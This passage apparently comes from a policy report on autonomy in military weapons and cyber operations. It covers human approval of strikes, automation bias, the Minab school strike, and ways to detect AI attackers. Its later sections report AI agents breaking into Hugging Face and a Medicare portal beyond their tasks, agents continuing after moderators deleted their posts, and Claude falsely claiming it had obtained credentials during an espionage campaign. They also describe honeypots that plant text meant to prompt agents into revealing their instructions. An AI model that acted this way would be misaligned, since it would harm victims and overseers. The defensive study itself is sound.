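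The war in Ukraine provides better evidence. According to Steckler, each side makes millions of uncrewed systems a year, mostly small drones that pilots steer using an onboard camera. Some have terminal guidance, which lets them keep flying at a target a person has already chosen if their radio link fails. Russia's V2U drone reportedly finds a target by itself.

If jamming is the main reason drones act alone, they should do so mostly where radio links fail, and the Russian army should also look for ways to keep its pilots in control. To keep pilots in control, both armies fly growing numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, because a jammer cannot block the signal in a cable. If the main reason were doctrine, and Russian commanders simply preferred to let machines decide, they would do so even where the radio link worked and would not go to much trouble to keep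 pilots connected.

Ukrainian companies have also built target recognition and terminal guidance into cheap drones, and one of them, The Fourth Law, supplies guidance modules for $300 per drone. American companies supply Ukraine with drones that have similar features. Ukraine's government and allies are very different from Russia's, but its engineers have responded to jamming in much the same way, and both armies' drones have used Nvidia's Jetson computers. This is fairly strong evidence that jamming explains most of the technology.

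Jamming does not explain every decision to use autonomy. It may explain why nobody was steering the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, but it did not force anyone to send an experimental weapon to a gas station with people sheltering nearby. A commander who cared more about civilians could have used the same drone against a fuel depot in open country. Such strikes are probably still rare. Steckler wrote a few weeks later that all uncrewed systems still needed at least one human pilot, although that is hard to reconcile with a drone that had no link to an operator.

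Human control also does not guarantee restraint. UN investigators concluded in 2025 that Russian drone pilots had deliberately attacked civilians in the Kherson region, and those pilots could see their victims on a screen. Russia could supervise all its drones closely and still use them illegally, so an army that expects Russian attacks on civilians should not assume that unsupervised AI will be the cause.

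### What the United States does

In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that the military makes sure "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but did not define "critical". The claim would be false if it covered every American weapon, since Patriot and Phalanx can both fire automatically. It is more plausible if it refers to decisions to attack. Either way, it is the same kind of evidence as an article in *PLA Daily*, an official assurance that outsiders cannot easily check.

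The war with Iran leaves it unclear how much a person in the loop can add. Steckler reports that image-recognition software increased the number of targets the U.S. military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised this to 5,000. Spending five minutes checking each of 5,000 targets would take about 417 hours, or 52 officers working eight-hour shifts. The United States could provide that many officers, but the figures do not show whether it did. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. If a person approved that strike, they did not catch the mistake.

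The Army plans to delegate more in cyber operations. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, an early-stage Army Cyber Command project. The command circulated a document to potential contractors calling for agents that can "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and are capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". These phrases do not specify whether a person would have to approve an attack. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a halt to AI development, called such a mandate "incredibly dangerous", partly because AI systems have already attacked computers that were not their intended targets. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities, so ECHOTRIBBLE would not need the senior reviews that an autonomous drone does.

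Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, has described a more cautious practice. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* quotes him as saying, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." He was discussing agents that search the Pentagon's own networks for intruders, so his remark is only partial reassurance about ECHOTRIBBLE.

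Eubank doesn't want to stay that cautious. After an exercise on defending networks with AI, he told reporters that if the Army uses AI only to augment people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). DefenseScoop reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, has described defensive agents that would respond together with a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". American officials therefore describe human responsibility as the current rule for cyber agents without promising to keep it.

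### The view from Beijing and Moscow

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its doctrine for choosing targets. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), an article for Chinese readers from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that people initiate actions under current American rules, but that the new doctrine envisages AI systems that initiate them under human control. It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' success with AI may require fully autonomous systems.

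Life.ru, which receives Russian government money, ran the headline *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), or "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars". A Russian who read only the headline would not learn that American rules still leave the initiative to people. Both outlets have an interest in making the United States look reckless, and their summaries may distort the doctrine, but they did not invent the story.

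A Chinese analyst could easily make NSPM-11's accusation against the United States. The analyst could cite Hegseth's memo on speed, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the planned Autonomous Warfare Command and Directive 3000.09, which does not require a human in the loop. A fair analyst would also mention the senior reviews, the testing rules and the Senate's draft limits, just as a fair American would mention what *PLA Daily* prints about human commanders. MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* reports that a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson has already responded to accounts of unrestricted American use by calling for military AI to be human-led.

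If each side assumes the worst, both can delegate when neither wanted to. Suppose two governments would both keep human approval if they were confident enough in each other, but each has read so much about the other's autonomous weapons that it sees only a one-half chance of restraint. With the scores in the second delegation game, keeping approval averages −3 and delegating averages −2.5, so both delegate and get −4 when both could have had 0. Each will then see the other's machines as proof that its suspicion was correct. If Sputnik summarised the new targeting doctrine accurately, American planners already think this way, since they treat adversaries' progress as a possible reason for full autonomy.

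### How much outsiders know

| | Weapons | Cyber operations | Planning software |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Official commitment to human control; practice largely unknown (low confidence) | One largely automated operation attributed to a state-sponsored group (moderate) | Strong demand and official insistence on human decisions; actual use unclear (low) |
| Russia | Mostly piloted; a few drones reportedly choose targets (moderate) | Degree of supervision unclear (low) | Degree of supervision unclear (low) |
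| United States | Automatic defences; officials say people approve attacks (moderate) | Officials say people still hold all the risk; more autonomous agents planned (moderate) | Heavy use against Iran; quality of human review unclear (moderate) |
| Ukraine | Mostly piloted; some drones finish an attack after losing their link (high) | Degree of supervision unclear (low) | Degree of supervision unclear (low) |

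The official American claim is therefore plausible for some Russian drones and at least one Chinese-sponsored hacking group, but unproven for Chinese weapons. Even so, China may be able to let its drones act alone by changing a setting, and it might do so on the first day of a war after years of careful supervision. American planners should prepare for that possibility without assuming China already does this.

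Captured drones would be the most useful source on Russia. Engineers could check whether a drone's software stores one particular target or a general category, whether it limits where and for how long the drone may search, and whether the drone searches for targets on its own by default or only after losing its link to the operator. Comparing the same model in heavily and lightly jammed parts of the front would help show whether this autonomy is a response to jamming or a matter of doctrine.

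China's weapons are harder to study because China is not using them in a war. Intelligence agencies would need its orders and exercise records, which could show who may switch on an automatic mode and what a weapon does when it loses contact. They could also measure the time between detecting a target and firing. Half a second is too short for a person to approve each shot, while a minute would allow time for approval but not prove that it happened.

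For planning software, the most useful evidence would be how often officers reject its proposals and whether they reject the bad ones. For a cyber agent, it would be the list of steps that need a person's permission. To measure the oversight gap, the Pentagon would also have to collect this information about its own forces, which should be much easier than collecting it about China's.

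## Does removing human approval win fights?

Removing human approval helps a force win when approval is delaying or blocking its attacks, but often something else is. Kendall's warning that a force with a human in the loop will lose assumes that approval is the slowest part of a fight. One way to test this assumption is to divide the decision cycle into five steps. Sensing means finding and identifying a target. Communication carries the report to the person who decides and the order back to the weapon. Approval is the time that person spends deciding. Movement brings the weapon to the target, and effect is the hit.

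### Where the time goes

These times are invented, except for the hour of approval in the last column.

| Step | Drone hunting a rocket launcher | Ship's gun against a missile | Airstrike with slow clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 60 s | 1 s | 2 min |
| Communication | 20 s | 0 s | 1 min |
| Approval | 30 s | 5 s | 60 min |
| Movement | 6 min | 1 s | 1 min |
| Effect | 10 s | 2 s | 1 min |
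| Total | 8 min | 9 s | 65 min |

Removing approval cuts the time the drone needs to attack from 8 minutes to 7.5, so it helps only if the launcher leaves between those two times. The officer could also study the picture while the drone is on its way, in which case approval would add no delay as long as the radio link held.

For the gun, approval decides the outcome. If the missile is six seconds away, nine seconds is too late and four is soon enough.

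The one-hour figure for the airstrike comes from Steckler's study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to attack in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A commander who cut an hour's wait back to five minutes would save 55 minutes with a person still in the loop. Removing the person would save only five more, even though this engagement looks like the best case for doing so because approval takes up nearly all of it.

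When there are many targets, the slowest step limits how fast a unit can attack. Suppose a unit has four launch crews that each need eight minutes to prepare and launch a drone. Together they launch one every two minutes, so an officer who spends 30 seconds on each target is idle most of the time, and removing her would not speed up the launches. With forty crews, the unit could launch a drone every 12 seconds, and she would slow it down. The unit could fix that by removing her or by adding two more officers.

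Steckler reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. The targeting software could reportedly help staff process 5,000 a day, nearly 15 times as many. Processing a target isn't the same as approving it, and the first day was much busier than the average. Still, American forces were probably not short of targets for most of the campaign, so faster approval would have added little. Steckler also notes that the faster strikes had not brought strategic success.

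### Hit rates in Ukraine

The most striking figures in favour of autonomy come from a March 2025 CSIS report that Steckler cites. It found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. If a drone costs $700 and 15% of them arrive, each arrival costs about $4,700. A $300 guidance module that raised the rate to 75% would cut that to about $1,300.

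These ranges are rough and don't come from a controlled trial. The best crews may get the guided drones first, or use them where jamming is worst, and either would distort the comparison. A drone can also reach its target without destroying it, and Steckler notes that the strikes remain imprecise.

More importantly, the pilot still chooses the target before terminal guidance takes over. The guidance helps because the drone no longer needs communication in its last seconds. The figures are therefore good evidence for letting a drone finish an attack, but not for letting it choose its own target.

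To test that, researchers would have to compare drones that choose their own targets, like the second brigade's, with drones that finish an attack a pilot began. They would need to use both kinds against similar targets under similar jamming, and count hits on decoys and friendly vehicles as well as on enemy vehicles. Neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have published such a comparison.

Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 even though cheap guidance modules were already available, which suggests that pilots still add a lot. Steckler quotes an analyst who thinks at least 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. The best recognition software that fits on a small drone performs roughly 30% worse than its laboratory version, and it may struggle to tell a working tank from a wreck. Better chips will probably narrow this gap.

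### AI pilots against people

In August 2020 DARPA staged five simulated dogfights between an experienced F-16 pilot and an AI pilot from Heron Systems. The AI won all five. Both sides could use only guns. The AI received its opponent's exact position, which real sensors would not always supply, and took head-on shots that Air Force safety rules forbid in training.

DARPA then put AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The X-62A's safety pilots did not have to take over. DARPA did not disclose who won, and nobody fired a real weapon.

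The trials show that software can fly a fighter well at close range, where a fraction of a second matters. DARPA compared software with human pilots, and neither needed permission to fire, so the trials don't test Kendall's claim, which is about a machine that has to wait for a person.

In 2025 two European companies, Saab and Helsing, tried an arrangement closer to what the claim describes. Helsing's software flew a Gripen fighter in practice for long-range combat and told the pilot when to shoot. At such ranges, waiting for the pilot's decision adds little time. A missile that averages a kilometre per second needs 50 seconds to cover 50 km, so a pilot who takes two seconds to agree makes the attack about 4% longer. But the companies did not publish a comparison with the same software firing without the pilot's approval.

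### What reviewers catch

Even quick human approval is worth keeping only if it improves decisions. Psychologists have tested this in experiments on automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had only the gauges, while others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students who had it responded to the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's advice, students followed the advice about 65% of the time.

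That is a poor record, but these biased reviewers still rejected about a third of the bad advice. If officers did as well as the students, they would stop about 35 of every 100 wrong recommendations from a targeting system. Officers might do better because they have more training and more at stake, or worse because they may see only the machine's conclusion, while the students also had accurate gauges.

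Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran a larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. Training might therefore help, though a short introduction to AI could lead people to rely on it too much. The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

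In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security. She points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer handles the aircraft more safely than they do. The pilot watches and remains responsible. This example fairly illustrates how a person can make a task more dangerous by intervening. But catapult launches are nearly identical, and the Navy can check the computer against a long record of them, whereas nobody has a similar record for choosing targets in a town.

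AI agents may make review harder still. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, imagines a commander who tells an agent that a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The agent finds that three cameras picked up a little blue, the colour of the hostage's clothes, and picks the most likely truck. Because the agent chose what evidence to look for and how to interpret it, an officer who sees only the answer has little to judge. Davidovic concludes that, under current or foreseeable conditions, militaries cannot justify using such agents to merge data for lethal decisions.

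She acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have gone with such agents, and she bases her case on how the agents work rather than on an experiment. An officer could still catch some mistakes by knowing something the agent didn't, such as that the hostage had changed clothes. To catch the rest, the officer would need the camera pictures and time to look at them.

### Twenty seconds per target

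The best-known report of hurried review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said Lavender estimated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man. The officers also said the army had checked a sample of the system's choices and found about 10% of them wrong.

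If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of those errors. The Israeli military disputed the account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or its records.

If the officers were right, the army had time for a real review, at least of targets like these, so a need for speed doesn't explain the 20-second checks very well. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 people would take about 6,200 hours, which 26 officers working eight-hour shifts could manage in a month. The officers also said that the army often attacked these men at home, where it could find them again, so most would not have escaped during a longer check.

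### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission found that an American airstrike with two cruise missiles killed 157 people there, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty International counted 156 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Air Force Times reports that the school had its own website and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

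The evidence that the United States hit the school is strong, although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the site had been struck. By late October the Pentagon had not published its investigation.

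The cause of the mistake is less certain, because most accounts rely on unnamed officials. The accounts broadly agree that American records still listed the school as a military site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that an analyst had noted changes there in 2019. The note never reached commanders because the analyst used a tool that was not connected to the official target database.

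In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's Cohen reports a more serious allegation from his sources, that senior commanders bypassed warnings for the sake of "expediency" when the intelligence was badly out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the warnings were built into the software for developing targets. If these accounts are right, the software gave useful warnings and commanders overrode them.

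AI's role in the Iran school strike is disputed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and others who blame the people who built the target list over many years. He argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this error, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. According to EconoTimes' summary, a later Bloomberg investigation found that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude, which works with Maven, does not directly create targets.

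These accounts are compatible. People may have left an old entry in the database, Maven may have recommended it, and officers may have accepted the recommendation without looking further. Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision, but that is his opinion, not a finding. The UN mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, which is not a court verdict either.

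On any of these accounts, removing human approval would not have saved the school, because a machine that relied on the same database would have attacked the same building. Striking quickly also gained little, because the target could not move and an extra hour of checking would have made almost no difference to the campaign. Bloomberg's sources said that the military's specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike.

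The military has since used AI to strengthen its checks. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts tell whether a building is civilian. Officers also review planned targets more thoroughly. Maven still can't correct the official database, so a person has to act on its warnings.

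### What errors cost

Mistakes can cancel the advantage of attacking faster. Suppose a force has 100 missiles and won't get more for a month. Without review, 20 of them hit decoys or empty buildings and 80 destroy real targets. With review, only five are wasted this way, and the other 95 destroy real targets if none of the targets move. Skipping review destroys more targets only if more than about 16% of them would move during the checks. That's unlikely if the targets are bunkers, but it could happen if they are rocket launchers. Even then, the force that checked would have unfired missiles left.

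Friendly fire is a particular danger for drones that search for targets without a link to their operators. Hundreds of systems operate at once along the front in Ukraine, and Steckler describes frequent friendly fire and radio interference there. Once a drone loses contact, its operators cannot update it when their own infantry moves into the search area. Jamming is therefore the strongest reason to let a drone act alone, but it also makes the drone's mistakes more likely.

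Gallego fears that a deadly accident could lead to the loss of a base, which would slow the force. If a host country closed an airfield and aircraft had to fly from one 1,500 km farther from the target, each trip there would take about 100 minutes longer at 900 km/h, which is more than the longest wait for approval in Steckler's examples. Nobody can say how likely a host is to react this way, but a planner who counts the minutes saved by removing approval should also count this possible delay.

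A force can offset some of the damage from a mistake by learning from it. According to Cohen's sources, after Minab the regional command let only a handful of officers see the interviews from its investigation, although commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the information.

### What slows American drones

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, groups the obstacles to autonomous drones in the American military into eight kinds: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and oversight. Only oversight is about human approval. He expects oversight to be tightest for armed drones, since a commander who answers for each use of force will want to make that decision. But most of the delays in his cases came before there was a drone to approve.

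The Replicator programme, which the Biden administration began in 2023, was supposed to deliver several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025, but by then it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine because early tests had not prepared them for such heavy jamming. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy for much of the shortfall. American factories also depend on China for batteries and rare earths, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States costs 100 times as much.

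Troops may not use the systems they are given. The Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle. Some units left the drones behind when they deployed. In 2024 the captain of a warship facing Houthi attacks delayed installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Removing human approval would not have enabled the Shadow to fly in stronger wind, and it would probably have made the captain more reluctant to install the update.

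Steckler's study is based on cases and interviews, so it cannot measure how much delay each obstacle causes. It is also about how fast a military adopts drones, whereas Kendall was talking about how fast it fights. For a force that already had millions of drones, human approval might be the main limit. The United States is not yet in that position. Steckler would keep strict testing and clear accountability because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust.

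### Which tasks cannot wait

Waiting for human approval is a handicap in last-second defence against missiles and large drone attacks, and in isolating infected computers at night. Militaries already automate much of this work.

Jammed attack drones are a harder case because requiring approval just before the strike will often stop the attack. The Ukrainian figures suggest that a force can regain much of its effectiveness by having pilots choose the target before the link fails, but the pilot must be able to see the target, such as a parked launcher. If the launcher is hidden under trees beyond the jamming, the second brigade has a real advantage, though nobody has published how often its kind of drone picks the right target.

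Human approval is only a small disadvantage in strikes on fixed buildings and in most long-range strikes, because the force can check targets before the war or while the weapon is on its way. The same is probably true in long-range air combat, but the published trials are inconclusive.

For planning software, we lack a figure for how many bad targets reviewers reject when they have 20 seconds, five minutes or an hour. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes software that will lengthen the queue of proposals, so that figure matters more each year. An army could measure it by planting known mistakes in an exercise's target lists. In the same exercise, it could test the value of approval by timing all five steps, then repeating the fight without approval and counting both friendly and enemy vehicles hit.

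## Can a defender tell that an attacker is an unsupervised machine?

A defender can often tell that an attack is under way, and sometimes that a machine is running it, but can rarely tell in time whether a person is supervising the machine. Each question is harder than the last because the evidence is farther from the defender. An attack shows up on the defender's own radar or servers. The defender has to infer from the attacker's behavior whether a machine is running it. Supervision happens at the attacker's end, where a person may be approving each step, watching a screen or sleeping, and the defender may see the same drone or network traffic in all three cases.

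Knowing whether an attacker is an unsupervised machine would help a defender choose a response. Decoys work better against a machine if nobody checks its targets. Threats may also work differently, since Generous and colleagues argue that a powerful AI outside human control might not respond to threats of retaliation at all. And if the machine is doing something its owner never wanted, calling the owner may end the attack sooner than firing a missile.

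### Drones without a radio link

Many drone detectors are radio receivers that pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot. They are fairly cheap, they don't reveal their position by transmitting, and they can often identify the model of drone. Several receivers together can locate the drone and sometimes its pilot.

Radio silence is poor evidence about whether a drone is supervised. The drones that flew preset routes to American bases in the Middle East had no pilot to send signals to, and a drone like Russia's V2U may not need a pilot while it searches. But drones that trail a fibre-optic cable are just as silent, and they are the most closely piloted drones at the front, steered by a person all the way to the target. A radio signal doesn't prove much either, since a drone can send video to a screen that nobody is watching.

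Other sensors detect the aircraft itself. Radar measures its position and speed, even at night or in cloud. A small drone reflects about as much as a bird, but some radars can recognise the rapid flicker that spinning propellers add to the echo. Hills and buildings hide low drones from radar, but microphones can help there because they don't need a clear view. Their range is short, and wind or traffic noise shortens it further. If a microphone can detect a drone approaching at 150 km/h from 500 metres away, the sound takes about a second and a half to arrive, which leaves the defender about ten seconds.

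Cameras can show what kind of drone is attacking and whether it carries a bomb, as long as something else locates it first. Heat sensors can do the same in the dark, but small electric motors are much harder to detect than petrol engines. A base that combines these sensors has a good chance of noticing an attack by silent drones, but none of the sensors can show whether a person or a machine chose the target.

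A drone's behaviour offers some hints. If forty drones change course within the same half second, software is probably coordinating them. If a drone with no cable keeps following a swerving truck while the defender jams its radio link, it must be steering itself. But a pilot may have picked out that truck before the link failed. The defender would need to see the drone's memory or its crew's orders to know whether it was sent after that particular truck or any truck it found.

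Engineers can sometimes recover that memory from the wreckage, but only after the attack. The forensic analysis in Zaporizhzhia did not show what the crew had chosen.

### Signs of an agent in a network

Network defenders have more evidence to examine, because networks record many of an intruder's steps. One sign of an AI agent is its speed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the developer's own account of an operation that used Claude. It reports sustained rates of several operations per second and describes them as physically impossible for people.

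Agents also work without breaks. According to Fortune (2026), an agent that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July 2026. That is about three actions a minute, day and night, for four days. One person could keep up that pace for only an hour or two, but a team could work in shifts, and an ordinary script, which carries out a fixed list of commands, can run faster than any agent without stopping. A fast, sustained pace therefore helps a defender rule out a lone human typist, but it doesn't distinguish an agent from older automation.

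Language models also make characteristic mistakes. During the 2025 campaign, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic could read those false claims because Claude ran on its service. A victim would have seen only failed logins, which look much like ordinary password guessing.

A victim may learn more from how an intruder reacts to failure. Most of the actions in the Hugging Face intrusion failed too, and the company told Fortune that agents can replace failed paths faster than earlier attackers could. A script that hits an error usually repeats the step or moves to the next one on its list, while an agent reads the error message and adapts its next attempt to it, as a skilled person would, but within seconds.

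The most direct test is to plant text that only a language model is likely to obey. The defender sets up a decoy computer, called a honeypot, and hides a message there asking any AI reader to enter a harmless made-up command. A script will normally ignore the message because it can't interpret text. A person could obey, but would need time to read the message and type the command. An intruder that obeys almost at once is probably an agent.

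### Eight suspects in eight million attempts

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, tried to detect AI attackers on the public internet. They set up deliberately vulnerable servers at ten addresses in various countries and gave some of them names that sounded like government or defence sites. They placed messages to AI models in the login screen, in the servers' replies to common commands and in files. An intruder that obeyed the first message received a second one designed to make it reveal its original instructions.

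Reworr and Volkov found in tests beforehand that AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds. Most of the ordinary scripted bots that attacked the servers also replied faster than 1.7 seconds, so response time alone would have flagged a huge number of them as AI agents. The researchers therefore used the planted text to separate agents from scripted bots, and response time to separate agents from people.

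In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight, or about one in a million, came from possible AI agents. One suspect obeyed the planted message with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, though it never revealed its instructions. Another obeyed but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person who had happened to follow the message, which would make it a false alarm.

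The slow intruder could also have been an agent that waited for a person to approve each command. Reworr and Volkov designed their test to find autonomous attackers, so they treat long delays as a sign of a human, but waiting for approval would cause the same delays. The test is therefore least able to recognise supervised agents, which a defender would want to distinguish from unsupervised ones.

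The count may also be too low, because the trial missed agents that ignored the planted text. The servers were open to anyone, whereas a state's hackers may spend their time on specific, better-protected targets. And the trial ended by January 2025, before today's agents existed, so it is weak evidence of how common they are now.

Planted text is also becoming less reliable. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, notes that developers increasingly train models to resist it. Attackers can also warn their agents about honeypots. An attack agent called Rouxii identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions included clues about what to look for, compared with 19% without them. Adding such clues takes almost no effort, so honeypots may soon catch mainly careless attackers, and a military opponent is less likely to be careless than an opportunistic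 criminal.

Defenders can get stronger evidence by getting their own code to run on the attacker's computer, though this is no longer purely defensive. *Say Shibboleth* describes a system, BlackSea, that leaves booby-trapped files on a honeypot. An attacker who takes the files ends up running the defender's code, which can identify the software the attacker uses.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

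Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, when sustained activity on its service triggered its detection systems. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims. The group behind the campaign had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

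By its estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval before Claude moved from scouting a network to breaking in, before it used stolen passwords to go deeper, and before it took data out. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing a way to exploit it, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a stolen database, and an operator spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep.

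Human operators therefore approved the most serious steps of this supposedly autonomous attack. This arrangement resembles the stakes-based limits that Oktenli proposes for weapons. The attackers may have chosen it for practical reasons, since somebody had to check which of Claude's claims were true. Anthropic does not report how carefully the operators read what they approved.

A victim could hardly have known about these approvals. Its logs might have shown three hours of scanning, a five-minute pause and then a break-in. During the pause, an operator could have been reading Claude's findings, Claude could have been preparing the next step, or the software could have been dealing with another target. Anthropic could see more because the operators' instructions passed through its servers, but it still had to estimate how the work was divided between the operators and Claude from the pace,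 volume and pattern of requests. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer would have been able to notice.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its AI-based monitoring connected several warning signs and flagged a break-in, which the company judged an autonomous agent to have run from beginning to end. It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The security company Elastic argues that its existing rules watch for the kinds of behaviour involved, so a defender could have noticed this intrusion without knowing that an agent was behind it.

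The company's investigators first gave the attack logs to commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards unexpectedly blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers. A military that plans to analyse attacks at this speed should have such a model ready in advance.

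Hugging Face did not know that the agent belonged to OpenAI, which had not meant to attack anyone. It reasonably assumed the attack was deliberate and went to law enforcement. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI got in touch on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack, to ask whether it had been affected. OpenAI realised that its own agent was the intruder only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. People familiar with the investigation told iTnews that OpenAI had noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face contained the threat (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). So during the attack even the agent's owner could not have told Hugging Face that nobody was supervising it.

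An OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website in June without the defender noticing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health statistics agency. It then hacked into a reporting portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

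OpenAI found the breach in August while reviewing billions of old runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later, twelve weeks after the breach, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted anything or set up continuing access.

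The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. A foreign intelligence service preparing a larger theft might do the same, so if a Services Australia analyst had been watching that morning, she would have had good reason to suspect a spy. The agent's actions were unauthorised, but nobody appears to have intended any harm to Australia. The analyst would not have been able to learn that from anything on the server. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the incident and refers to AI cyber behaviour "whether malicious or unintentional".

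Governments are not organised to make that distinction. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, concludes that the government had designed and tested its procedures well for malicious activity, but not for identifying and responding to novel incidents of this kind. A military would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. An adversary's planning agent, told only to estimate how much fuel a port can supply, might break into a naval logistics server because the figures were there.

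An outsider can sometimes infer that agents are supervised when a supervisor intervenes. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI agents had been posting messages to each other on a German wiki. They tried to carry on after moderators began deleting their pages, but stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. Researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably noticed and shut the agents down. That inference is sensible, but it became possible only once somebody stepped in. Until a supervisor intervenes, an outsider can't tell whether agents have no supervisor or have one who approves of their actions.

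### When half the alerts are wrong

A detector has the same problem with rare agents that Patriot had with rare missiles in 2003. Suppose a military finds 1,000 intrusions in its networks in a year, and agents ran 50 of them. Its detector recognises 90% of the agents and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other intrusions. It would correctly flag 45 intrusions and wrongly flag about 48, so about half of its alarms would be false.

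| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ran the intrusion | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No agent | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 92.5 | 907.5 | 1,000 |

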